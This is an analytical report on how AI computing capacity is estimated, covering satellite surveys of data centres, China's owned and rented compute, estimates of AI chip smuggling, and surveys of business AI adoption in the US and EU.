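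That range assumes that staff have identified the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, applied the wrong model and got 1.5 GW. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a mistake that only doubled the estimate might have looked believable.

Satellite images reveal very little about some data centres. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside, and the cooling model does not cover them. Staff need other evidence for these sites, such as the air quality permits that American data centres normally require for their diesel generators. The permits list the number and size of the generators, which are often enough to run the whole site. But operators sometimes install much less backup power,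 especially at the largest AI data centres.

The best estimates combine several kinds of evidence. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that Oracle and OpenAI use. Some came from reported figures and others from Epoch AI's own models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### What another group found

The method has had little independent testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites, but its researcher had also worked on Epoch AI's database and drew on its data. For one of the sites, xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, the power estimates of 200 to 500 MW are Epoch AI's own. The published capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the match is only weak evidence of the method's accuracy.

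The other site gives more useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a model. Khazna was building a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and announced on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the visible metal structures were only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna might have meant something else by the phrase. The company had also said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase. A database that relied on the original date would have counted the site as operating more than a year too early.

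Images can also show whether a company is keeping to its permits. According to the Federation, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus when xAI had permits for only 15. A satellite image from October showed 12. The Federation considers satellite images good for following construction but poor for finding data centres from scratch or monitoring finished ones. Epoch AI's experience in Mississippi fits this, since its staff knew which county to search.

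### How much of the world's computing the databases cover

Before it began the data-centre database, Epoch AI compiled a list of GPU clusters, the same dataset that lies behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. It has more than 500 entries, but Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that in early 2025 they held only 10 to 20% of the world's computing power in such clusters. The share varied a great deal by type of chip:

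| Chips | Share on the list |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 12% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for sale in China | about 2% |

The share of computing power that the list captured also varied by company, from 43% for Meta to 10% for Amazon's cloud business and none for Apple. This makes the list a poor basis for ranking companies, because if Meta and Amazon had owned equal amounts of computing power, the list would have shown Meta with more than four times as much.

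The data-centre database covers more with far fewer entries, because it concentrates on the largest sites. Its coverage was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It reached 46% on 3 December. The growth is approximate, because the 15% was a share of chips delivered and the 46% is a share of chips deployed. TechSpot misreported the 15% as the hidden share of the world's AI computing, when it was the share Epoch AI had found.

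The accuracy of the 46% coverage figure depends on the chip-sales estimates. Epoch AI estimates the computing power at the sites in its database from images and other local evidence, then divides by a world total derived from chip sales. If the true world total were 20% higher, coverage would be 38%. The 90% interval of 30 to 79% means that the database could be missing between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing.

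Each database also uses data from the other. Epoch AI uses its data on chip owners to guess which chips are at a site. Its figure for xAI's chips, in turn, comes from its analysis of data centres, as does part of its figure for Amazon's. To avoid circularity, it guesses the chips at a site using only ownership data that doesn't come from data centres. But a match between the two databases on xAI still wouldn't be independent confirmation, since one figure is derived from the other.

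Most of the sites are in the United States. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the database more balanced. But there are many data centres below 100 MW, and together they could hold a significant amount of computing power that searching for more giant sites would miss.

### Owners, hosts and users

Epoch AI's database of chip owners divides the worldwide total among companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns TPUs totalling almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Mistakes in dividing the chips can also change the total. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

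OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its from Google and Amazon, but Epoch AI warns against assuming that either developer rents everything these companies own. Rental deals are often secret, and even at the Omaha data centre, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user.

The difference between owning chips and using them matters most for China, because US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. In December 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. A count by owner or location would put those chips in Japan, although the user is Chinese. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Such deals were legal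 when the Carnegie Endowment described them, before the November 2026 US rule on remote access. Much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers under five- to seven-year contracts, so national comparisons could count these chips for the wrong country for years.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100e that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the chips that American AI developers use left 11 million, and a closer look at the "Other" category reduced this to 9 million. Chinese companies would reach the upper figure only if they rented all the computing available to rent worldwide.

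The lower figure comes from press reports of Chinese companies' deals, and King thinks it is probably close to the truth if the reports are accurate. But journalists won't have found every deal. Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated about 1 million H100e, which would increase China's computing power by at least 80%. Nobody can narrow the range much without the cloud companies' customer records. King knows of no provider that shares its total with the public or the US government.

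### How much computing China has

Estimates of China's total have to allow for these rentals as well as for chips inside the country. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst tried to count every chip China had obtained by any route. Another ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. This demand estimate was about 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as the chip count, and the two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand. The agreement is encouraging, but the demand estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and its author accepted that both could be wrong by similar amounts.

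Chinese officials give a lower number. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a total of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025, a figure from a Chinese industry conference. An EFLOPS here is a billion billion 16-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so 788 EFLOPS equals roughly 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC projected 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100s.

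Those figures may be consistent with ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggled chips, about a third of China's total. That leaves roughly 1.3 million from other sources, fairly close to IDC's projection. If the official total excludes smuggled chips and those rented abroad, most of the difference disappears, but this is a guess about what the officials counted.

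The US Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* uses Epoch AI's list of clusters to compare countries. It lists 359 EFLOPS for China and 1,401 for the United States in July 2025, which would give China 18% of the recorded total and the United States 69%. Federal Reserve staff describe the Chinese figure as a lower bound because coverage is limited and information about China's computing is scarce. The American figure is also incomplete, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

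The share of China's computing power that the list covers is unclear. The Federal Reserve's 359 EFLOPS is 46% of the official total from a month earlier, but Epoch AI estimates that the list covered 10 to 20% of China's computing power from the end of 2020 to the end of 2024, measured against IDC's total, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips made for China. These percentages probably differ because the totals include different chips or the researchers selected different clusters. An estimate of China's total scaled up from the listed clusters would therefore depend heavily on which coverage figure was used.

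Satellite images avoid some of this confusion, at least for individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Staff used small signs in the images to date the opening of each building. In June 2025 they judged that Building 1 was running because some of its cooling fans had left coloured traces. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade appears in more than one place. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

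By August 2026 three buildings were operating at Horinger, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents. The site had 72% of the power of Google's Omaha site but only 41% of the computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

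By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei's chips from 2024 and 2025 came to about 710,000 H100e, and Horinger could hold at most 11% of them. The rest are elsewhere, perhaps in many smaller data centres that are harder to find, so the 7% figure does not measure the gap between the two countries.

Future capacity is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, but the projection depends on local claims that it can't check with satellite images. For one building, it took the completion date from a local government announcement and added three months for installing servers to get an estimated opening date. For another, it multiplied a reported capacity of 100,000 chips by the reported share of racks in use in the area, about 76%. The Federal Reserve had so little information about planned Chinese sites that it left China out of its chart of capacity to 2030.

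## Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers have mostly relied on indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips smugglers have taken to China, but these cover only the smuggling that someone noticed. Nvidia's accounts and satellite images do not show the total either.

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia developed to comply with the earlier rules. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by then, and the loss of that supply gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

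The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's, from April 2026. It covers chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025, so it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI divides smuggling into two stages: diversion, in which chips leave the legal supply chain, and resale inside China. Every smuggled chip goes through both, so counting chips at either stage should give roughly the same total.

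### Twelve alleged cases

Epoch AI listed twelve alleged cases of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. The total depends heavily on two large cases, which account for 252,000 H100e, or 89%.

The larger of these involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which sent them on to China. The prosecutors give a figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth reached China, but they also allege that most of the front company's servers ended up there. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100e and assumes that between half and all of that computing power reached China.

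The other large case is the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's equipment. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted. It thinks most of them were Blackwells, so it counts the 50,000 as 111,000 H100e. Its model lets the number that reached China range from zero to 50,000. That seems sensible, because the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit.

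The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but announced no charges against it in their joint statement of November 2026. A week later, the Commerce Department moved to put the company on a trade blacklist because of a "significant risk" of diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026), a much lower standard than proof. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to inventory its chips, which could show whether 50,000 are missing.

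Other recent reports about Megaspeed give mixed evidence of smuggling. Indonesian police raided a subsidiary and found rows of server racks without their chips, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. But Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Reuters reported records of Megaspeed contracts worth $13.3 billion for Nvidia hardware, some of them with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek account of that investigation, notes that the records don't show hardware reaching China. Two of the largest entries are amendments to an agreement to supply computing power, which looks more like rental than smuggling.

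The best physical evidence is a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to a rack it had legally shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that financing documents linked the rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. The rack shows that banned chips can get from Malaysia to Shanghai, but 72 chips are far too few to confirm a figure of 50,000.

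Reports on Megaspeed also repeatedly cite imports worth $4.6 billion, but over different periods. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, gives 2022 to 2025, whereas NDTV gives December 2024 to December 2025. Both reports probably rely on the same customs records, so the repetition doesn't make the figure more certain.

Court charges allow a rough check on one of the smaller cases. Epoch AI lists about 10,000 chips for Aperia, another Singapore company. Singapore prosecutors say that two firms bought 917 servers from Aperia between May 2024 and February 2025. If each server held eight chips, a common configuration, that would be about 7,300 chips. Aperia may have had other customers, so the two figures are compatible.

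### From the allegations to a median of 530,000

Epoch AI then had to make a deduction for allegations that are false or for chips that never arrived, and an addition for smuggling that nobody has discovered. In outline, the calculation is:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI estimates the total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. At the midpoints of its assumptions, three quarters of the Supermicro servers come to about 106,000 H100e, half of the missing Megaspeed chips to 55,000, and the ten smaller cases to 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces this to 153,000. If investigators and journalists have detected 25% of all smuggling, the real total is about 610,000.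 The median from the full simulation is somewhat lower, at 530,000.

Dividing by other detection rates shows how much depends on this one assumption:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true (282,000 H100e) | Total after the deductions (153,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

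The total at a 10% detection rate is eight times the total at 80%. The last column runs from 190,000 to 1.5 million, almost the same as Epoch AI's 90% interval for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million. So uncertainty about detection could account for nearly all of the stated uncertainty about diversion. The table also gives a reason to doubt Epoch AI's statement that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000, since the total is lower than that if the deductions are right and investigators have caught most of the smuggling.

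Epoch AI's main text gives a detection rate of 10 to 80%, with a median of 25%, but a footnote gives 10 to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. Using the footnote's range raises the lower end of the simplified total from 190,000 to 255,000 and barely changes the median or the upper end.

Both ranges are judgements. Epoch AI took into account detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which it considers more like chip diversion than drug smuggling is. It also argues that when investigators catch a repeat offender, they can also uncover earlier shipments, so more smuggling comes to light than officials stop.

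The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Tax authorities know who most taxpayers are and can choose whom to audit, but no agency has a complete list of AI chip owners, which suggests a lower detection rate for chips. But large deals are easier to notice than small ones. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. If the rates for tax evasion and fraud are shares of cases, investigators could have detected a higher share of smuggled chips than those rates imply, because the cases they miss are probably smaller.

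Smuggling also takes time to detect, and more allegations have appeared since April 2026. In October, US prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The news site The Information alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips to China, though Reuters could not verify this. The alleged shipments were mostly H100s and H200s, so they can't simply be the missing 50,000 chips, which Epoch AI took to be mainly Blackwells.

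If The Information is right, and the chips moved before 2026, that network alone would account for almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's whole list. This would mainly rule out the lowest totals. It wouldn't necessarily raise the median, because Epoch AI already assumes that about three quarters of smuggling was undetected.

### From vendors in China to a median of 700,000

For its resale-based estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. It took much of this method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

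Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors sold smuggled chips in 2024. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. There is much less evidence on how many chips each vendor sold. Many sellers had dozens of chips, while one vendor described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each vendor sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

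Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, gives about 118,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Neither extreme is likely, but the high estimate of sales per vendor is almost 60 times the low one, and nobody has sales records that would narrow that range.

For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200 because fewer journalists had reported on that year. It also allowed for vendors selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year while the H20 was banned, from April to July. The *Financial Times* had reported that over $1 billion worth of chips entered China in those months, almost $400 million of it through a single seller.

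Some Chinese companies may import smuggled chips without using a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of chips go through vendors and brokers, with a range of 57 to 96%, and scales its result up to cover the rest. Using the midpoints for 2024, this raises the estimate from 118,000 chips to about 144,000. Epoch AI makes this assumption partly because all the known diversion cases involved middlemen. This is weak support, because a company that smuggled chips for its own use would not need to advertise and would be harder for a journalist to find.

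Epoch AI's resale-side estimate, converted into H100 equivalents (H100e) and summed over the two years, has a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Does averaging the two sides make sense?

Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total at the median, 18% at the low end and 55% at the high end.

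Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate of 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000, even though Epoch AI gave diversion more weight. This is because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates, and both include a small chance of a very large total.

Averaging draws from each side's estimate can raise the median and narrow the spread without any new evidence. As a simplified example, suppose each side gives equal chances to 200,000, 500,000 and 1.6 million, so that each median is 500,000. The median of the averages across all nine possible pairs of draws is 900,000. The chance of a result as high as 1.6 million falls from one in three to one in nine, and so does the chance of one as low as 200,000.

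The narrower range is justified if the diversion and resale estimates are independent, because an error in one will often offset an error in the other. They use somewhat different evidence, since most of the diversion total comes from two large cases and the resale total from vendor counts. Five of the smaller cases appear in both estimates, but they add up to only about 9,000 H100e. The two estimates are meant to count the same chips, so doing so isn't a problem in itself.

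Some mistakes would affect both estimates. The same analysts judged how much smuggling journalists and prosecutors miss for each estimate. Epoch AI also assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count for about 2.5 H100e each. If the true share was lower, both estimates are too high, and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

Epoch AI could instead have treated the two sides as competing estimates and picked one at random for each draw. The median would then have been between 530,000 and 700,000. The lower end of the interval would have been between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. Given how much the two sides share, this wider interval seems safer than the published one.

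### Why three similar estimates aren't three confirmations

CNAS and ChinaTalk have also published estimates, and they overlap with Epoch AI's. These are the medians in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses CNAS's estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
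| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled. It assumed that about a third of them were older A100s, so Epoch AI converted the estimate to 103,000 H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk counted all 140,000 as equal to H100s, so its two-year total is probably about 37,000 too high under CNAS's assumptions.

CNAS (2023) simulated two large-scale smuggling routes before there was much evidence of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in other countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy chips in bulk and send some of them to China. The results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. By 2025, CNAS could draw on reports from six news outlets, but still described its estimate as an extrapolation from known cases.

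CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The listings are a different kind of evidence from press reports, but CNAS considers them patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers could easily advertise chips they didn't have, or list the same ones twice.

Almost a third of ChinaTalk's total is CNAS's figure for 2024. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation similar to CNAS's and used the same *Financial Times* report as Epoch AI. It also used the Supermicro case, which raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. (Epoch AI dates ChinaTalk's estimate to April 2025, but the Supermicro news came later.) Because one news story can change a median by 30%, estimates that use the same story will tend to move together.

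Epoch AI took its range for the number of vendors in 2024 and its usual range for sales per vendor from CNAS, and it thanks the people behind both earlier estimates for their feedback. The three estimates are therefore more like successive versions of one model than separate measurements. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical vendor sells, Epoch AI's resale figure is wrong too. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, most of which comes from Supermicro and Megaspeed, depends least on the earlier work.

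### A $3.2 billion gap in the customs records

Customs records are a better test because they don't depend on what journalists and prosecutors discover. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI described the gap as consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

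Smuggling could produce a gap like this because the exporter has more to hide than the importer. Selling restricted American chips isn't illegal in China, but exporting them from Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) describes 30 servers, declared as electrical components, that customs officers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026. If such a shipment reached China and the buyer declared it correctly, only the Chinese records would list it as servers.

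In Epoch AI's list of cases, the Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100e and Aperia's chips cost $25,000. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 660,000 estimate. That share is plausible for one of several smuggling routes.

Trade records can also differ for innocent reasons. Countries commonly record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to China through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia has large server factories. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has been mass-producing racks there since 2023.

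Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may also be missing from Malaysia's export figures. The two customs services might classify the same machine differently, for example as a server in one country and computer parts in the other. China's import values would normally include freight and insurance, but these costs couldn't explain why one figure is more than six times the other.

Many servers contain only ordinary processors, so even a real gap in server exports may not be a gap in banned chips. The comparison would be stronger evidence of smuggling if the gap was small before the export controls and grew as they tightened. It could also miss a lot of smuggling, because chips that reach China under a false label don't appear as servers in either country's records. CNAS found that some smugglers had labelled their shipments as tea or toys.

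Malaysia received enough equipment to make large-scale diversion possible. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. But many of those machines could have gone into Malaysia's own new data centres.

### Individual shipments in public records

C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 for explicit mentions of restricted chips. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Obscure companies sold the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

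In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth about $13.4 million, and Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million worth in a single day in March 2025. Some records lacked weight or freight figures, and some had suspiciously round values. But Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so chips may be sent there legitimately before they are sold.

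At $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips. The universities' purchases bring the total to roughly 500, or about 0.1% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Its search for chips by name can't find shipments with false labels, and its government records covered only six months. The study is useful evidence about routes and buyers, but it can't show whether Epoch AI's total is right.

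### What Nvidia says

Nvidia's statements about smuggling deserve attention because it has its own sales records and has inspected some customers' sites, but it also has a commercial interest. Tom's Hardware quoted its earlier claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Nvidia also told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

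Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed was harder to interpret. US authorities say that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but they did not explain why. Yet that October, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

In November 2026 Nvidia still said its own inquiry had found no evidence of diversion, according to Protos' *How Alice Huang helped Nvidia with Chinese export restrictions*. But it also said it blocks server makers' sales to Megaspeed and has restricted sales to Aivres, an American server maker partly owned by the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Nvidia has given the US government the documents the government requested about Megaspeed. Its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company is recruiting a chief compliance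 officer, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*.

After new US licensing rules on 19 November, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The pause is not an admission that its chips reached China through Megaspeed, but Nvidia has not publicly accounted for the 50,000 chips missing from its own count.

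## Surveys, company usage records and the private deployments they miss

Even a complete count of chips wouldn't show how many people or firms use AI. Statisticians survey them to find out, and some AI and software companies publish usage records, aggregated from their own logs. The estimates vary widely. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau found that about 18% of American firms used AI, while the 2026 *AI Index* gives a figure of 88% for organisations, from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

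### Three versions of one question

The Census Bureau's figure comes from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys a different group every two weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses replied each time, or one in ten of those surveyed, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Even with that many replies, the figure would be biased if firms that use AI were more or less likely to answer than other firms.

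Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A builder who had used a chatbot only to write emails could reasonably say no. The bureau then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms saying yes rose from about 10% to 17%. In manufacturing, Allen's figures imply a rise from about 5% to 12%.

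Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the Census Bureau's old question to estimate that 11% of Americans worked at firms using AI, a percentage point lower than before, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". A chart of the bureau's data in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, shows AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rising from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% the following February. Most of that jump probably came from the new wording. The earlier dip could still have been real, because the broader question changes the measured level without showing whether the old trend was right.

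On the broader question, the rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) gives the July figure. The rate reached 24.6% in early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the bureau's results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied.

The wording changed again on 19 October, when the bureau began asking businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, as Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reports.

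The first result was 24.2% and the next was 25.0%. The rate had previously moved by as much as 1.4 points between surveys, so no effect is visible yet. In health care the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had moved by at least three points four times in the previous year. The bureau also gave businesses a new list of examples, such as forecasting and pricing, which might have prompted more of them to say yes and could therefore have hidden a fall caused by the unfamiliar name.

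Sources can also date the same figure differently, which is a smaller problem. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a national rate of 19.8% as of 3 May, but Kent Applied lists 19.5% for that date and 19.8% for 19 April. The bureau uses the date it finished collecting answers, while Kent Applied uses the end of the two weeks that the question covered.

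### Why executives report 78%

Allen compares the Census Bureau's survey with two others from the same months. Individuals report their own use of generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, and executives report on their firms in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty.

| Survey | Who answers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Businesses | Firms that use AI | 18% |
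| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | Executives | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |

The Atlanta Fed weights firms by employment. Suppose one firm with 91 employees uses AI and nine firms with one employee each do not. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. The weighting matters in the United States because 57% of firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of workers. Larger firms are also more likely to use AI.

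Allen thinks that differences of this kind in samples and units explain most of the gap. But Census researchers have since weighted their results by employment, which raises the 18% only to 32% (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census Bureau's figure and the executives' figure. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the sectors where AI is most common, only 50 to 60% reported using it.

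Question wording seems to matter more. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A warehouse company that used robots but not language models would count towards the 78% but not towards the 54% for language models, so the longer list adds 24 points.

That leaves a 22-point gap between the Census Bureau's 32% and the executives' 54%. The like-for-like gap is probably wider, because the Census Bureau's question covers more than language models. Part of the gap may arise because executives know more about what their firms do, or because they feel pressure to say they are using AI to become more efficient. About 10 or 11% of the Census Bureau's respondents said they didn't know whether their firms used AI. If all those firms did, the unweighted rate would be about 29%. Allen also suggests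 that businesses used to the old Census question may still think it refers only to substantial use.

The gap also appears outside the United States. Researchers asked executives in three other countries similar questions and found that 71% of firms used AI in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The official figure for the European Union is 20%.

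The *AI Index* figure of 88% is close to what executives report, probably for the same reasons. It is reasonable evidence that most sizeable organisations use AI somewhere, but a poor estimate of the share of all firms that use it. It also doesn't measure how much organisations use AI. In the four-country survey, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% never used it. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had done so daily in the previous week.

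### Official figures for Europe

*The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026), from the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, reports results from harmonised surveys of firms and individuals. AI use among firms with at least ten employees rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's summary, *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports national rates ranging from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. The most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8% of firms, while only 8.8% used AI to generate written or spoken language, the use most people now associate with it.

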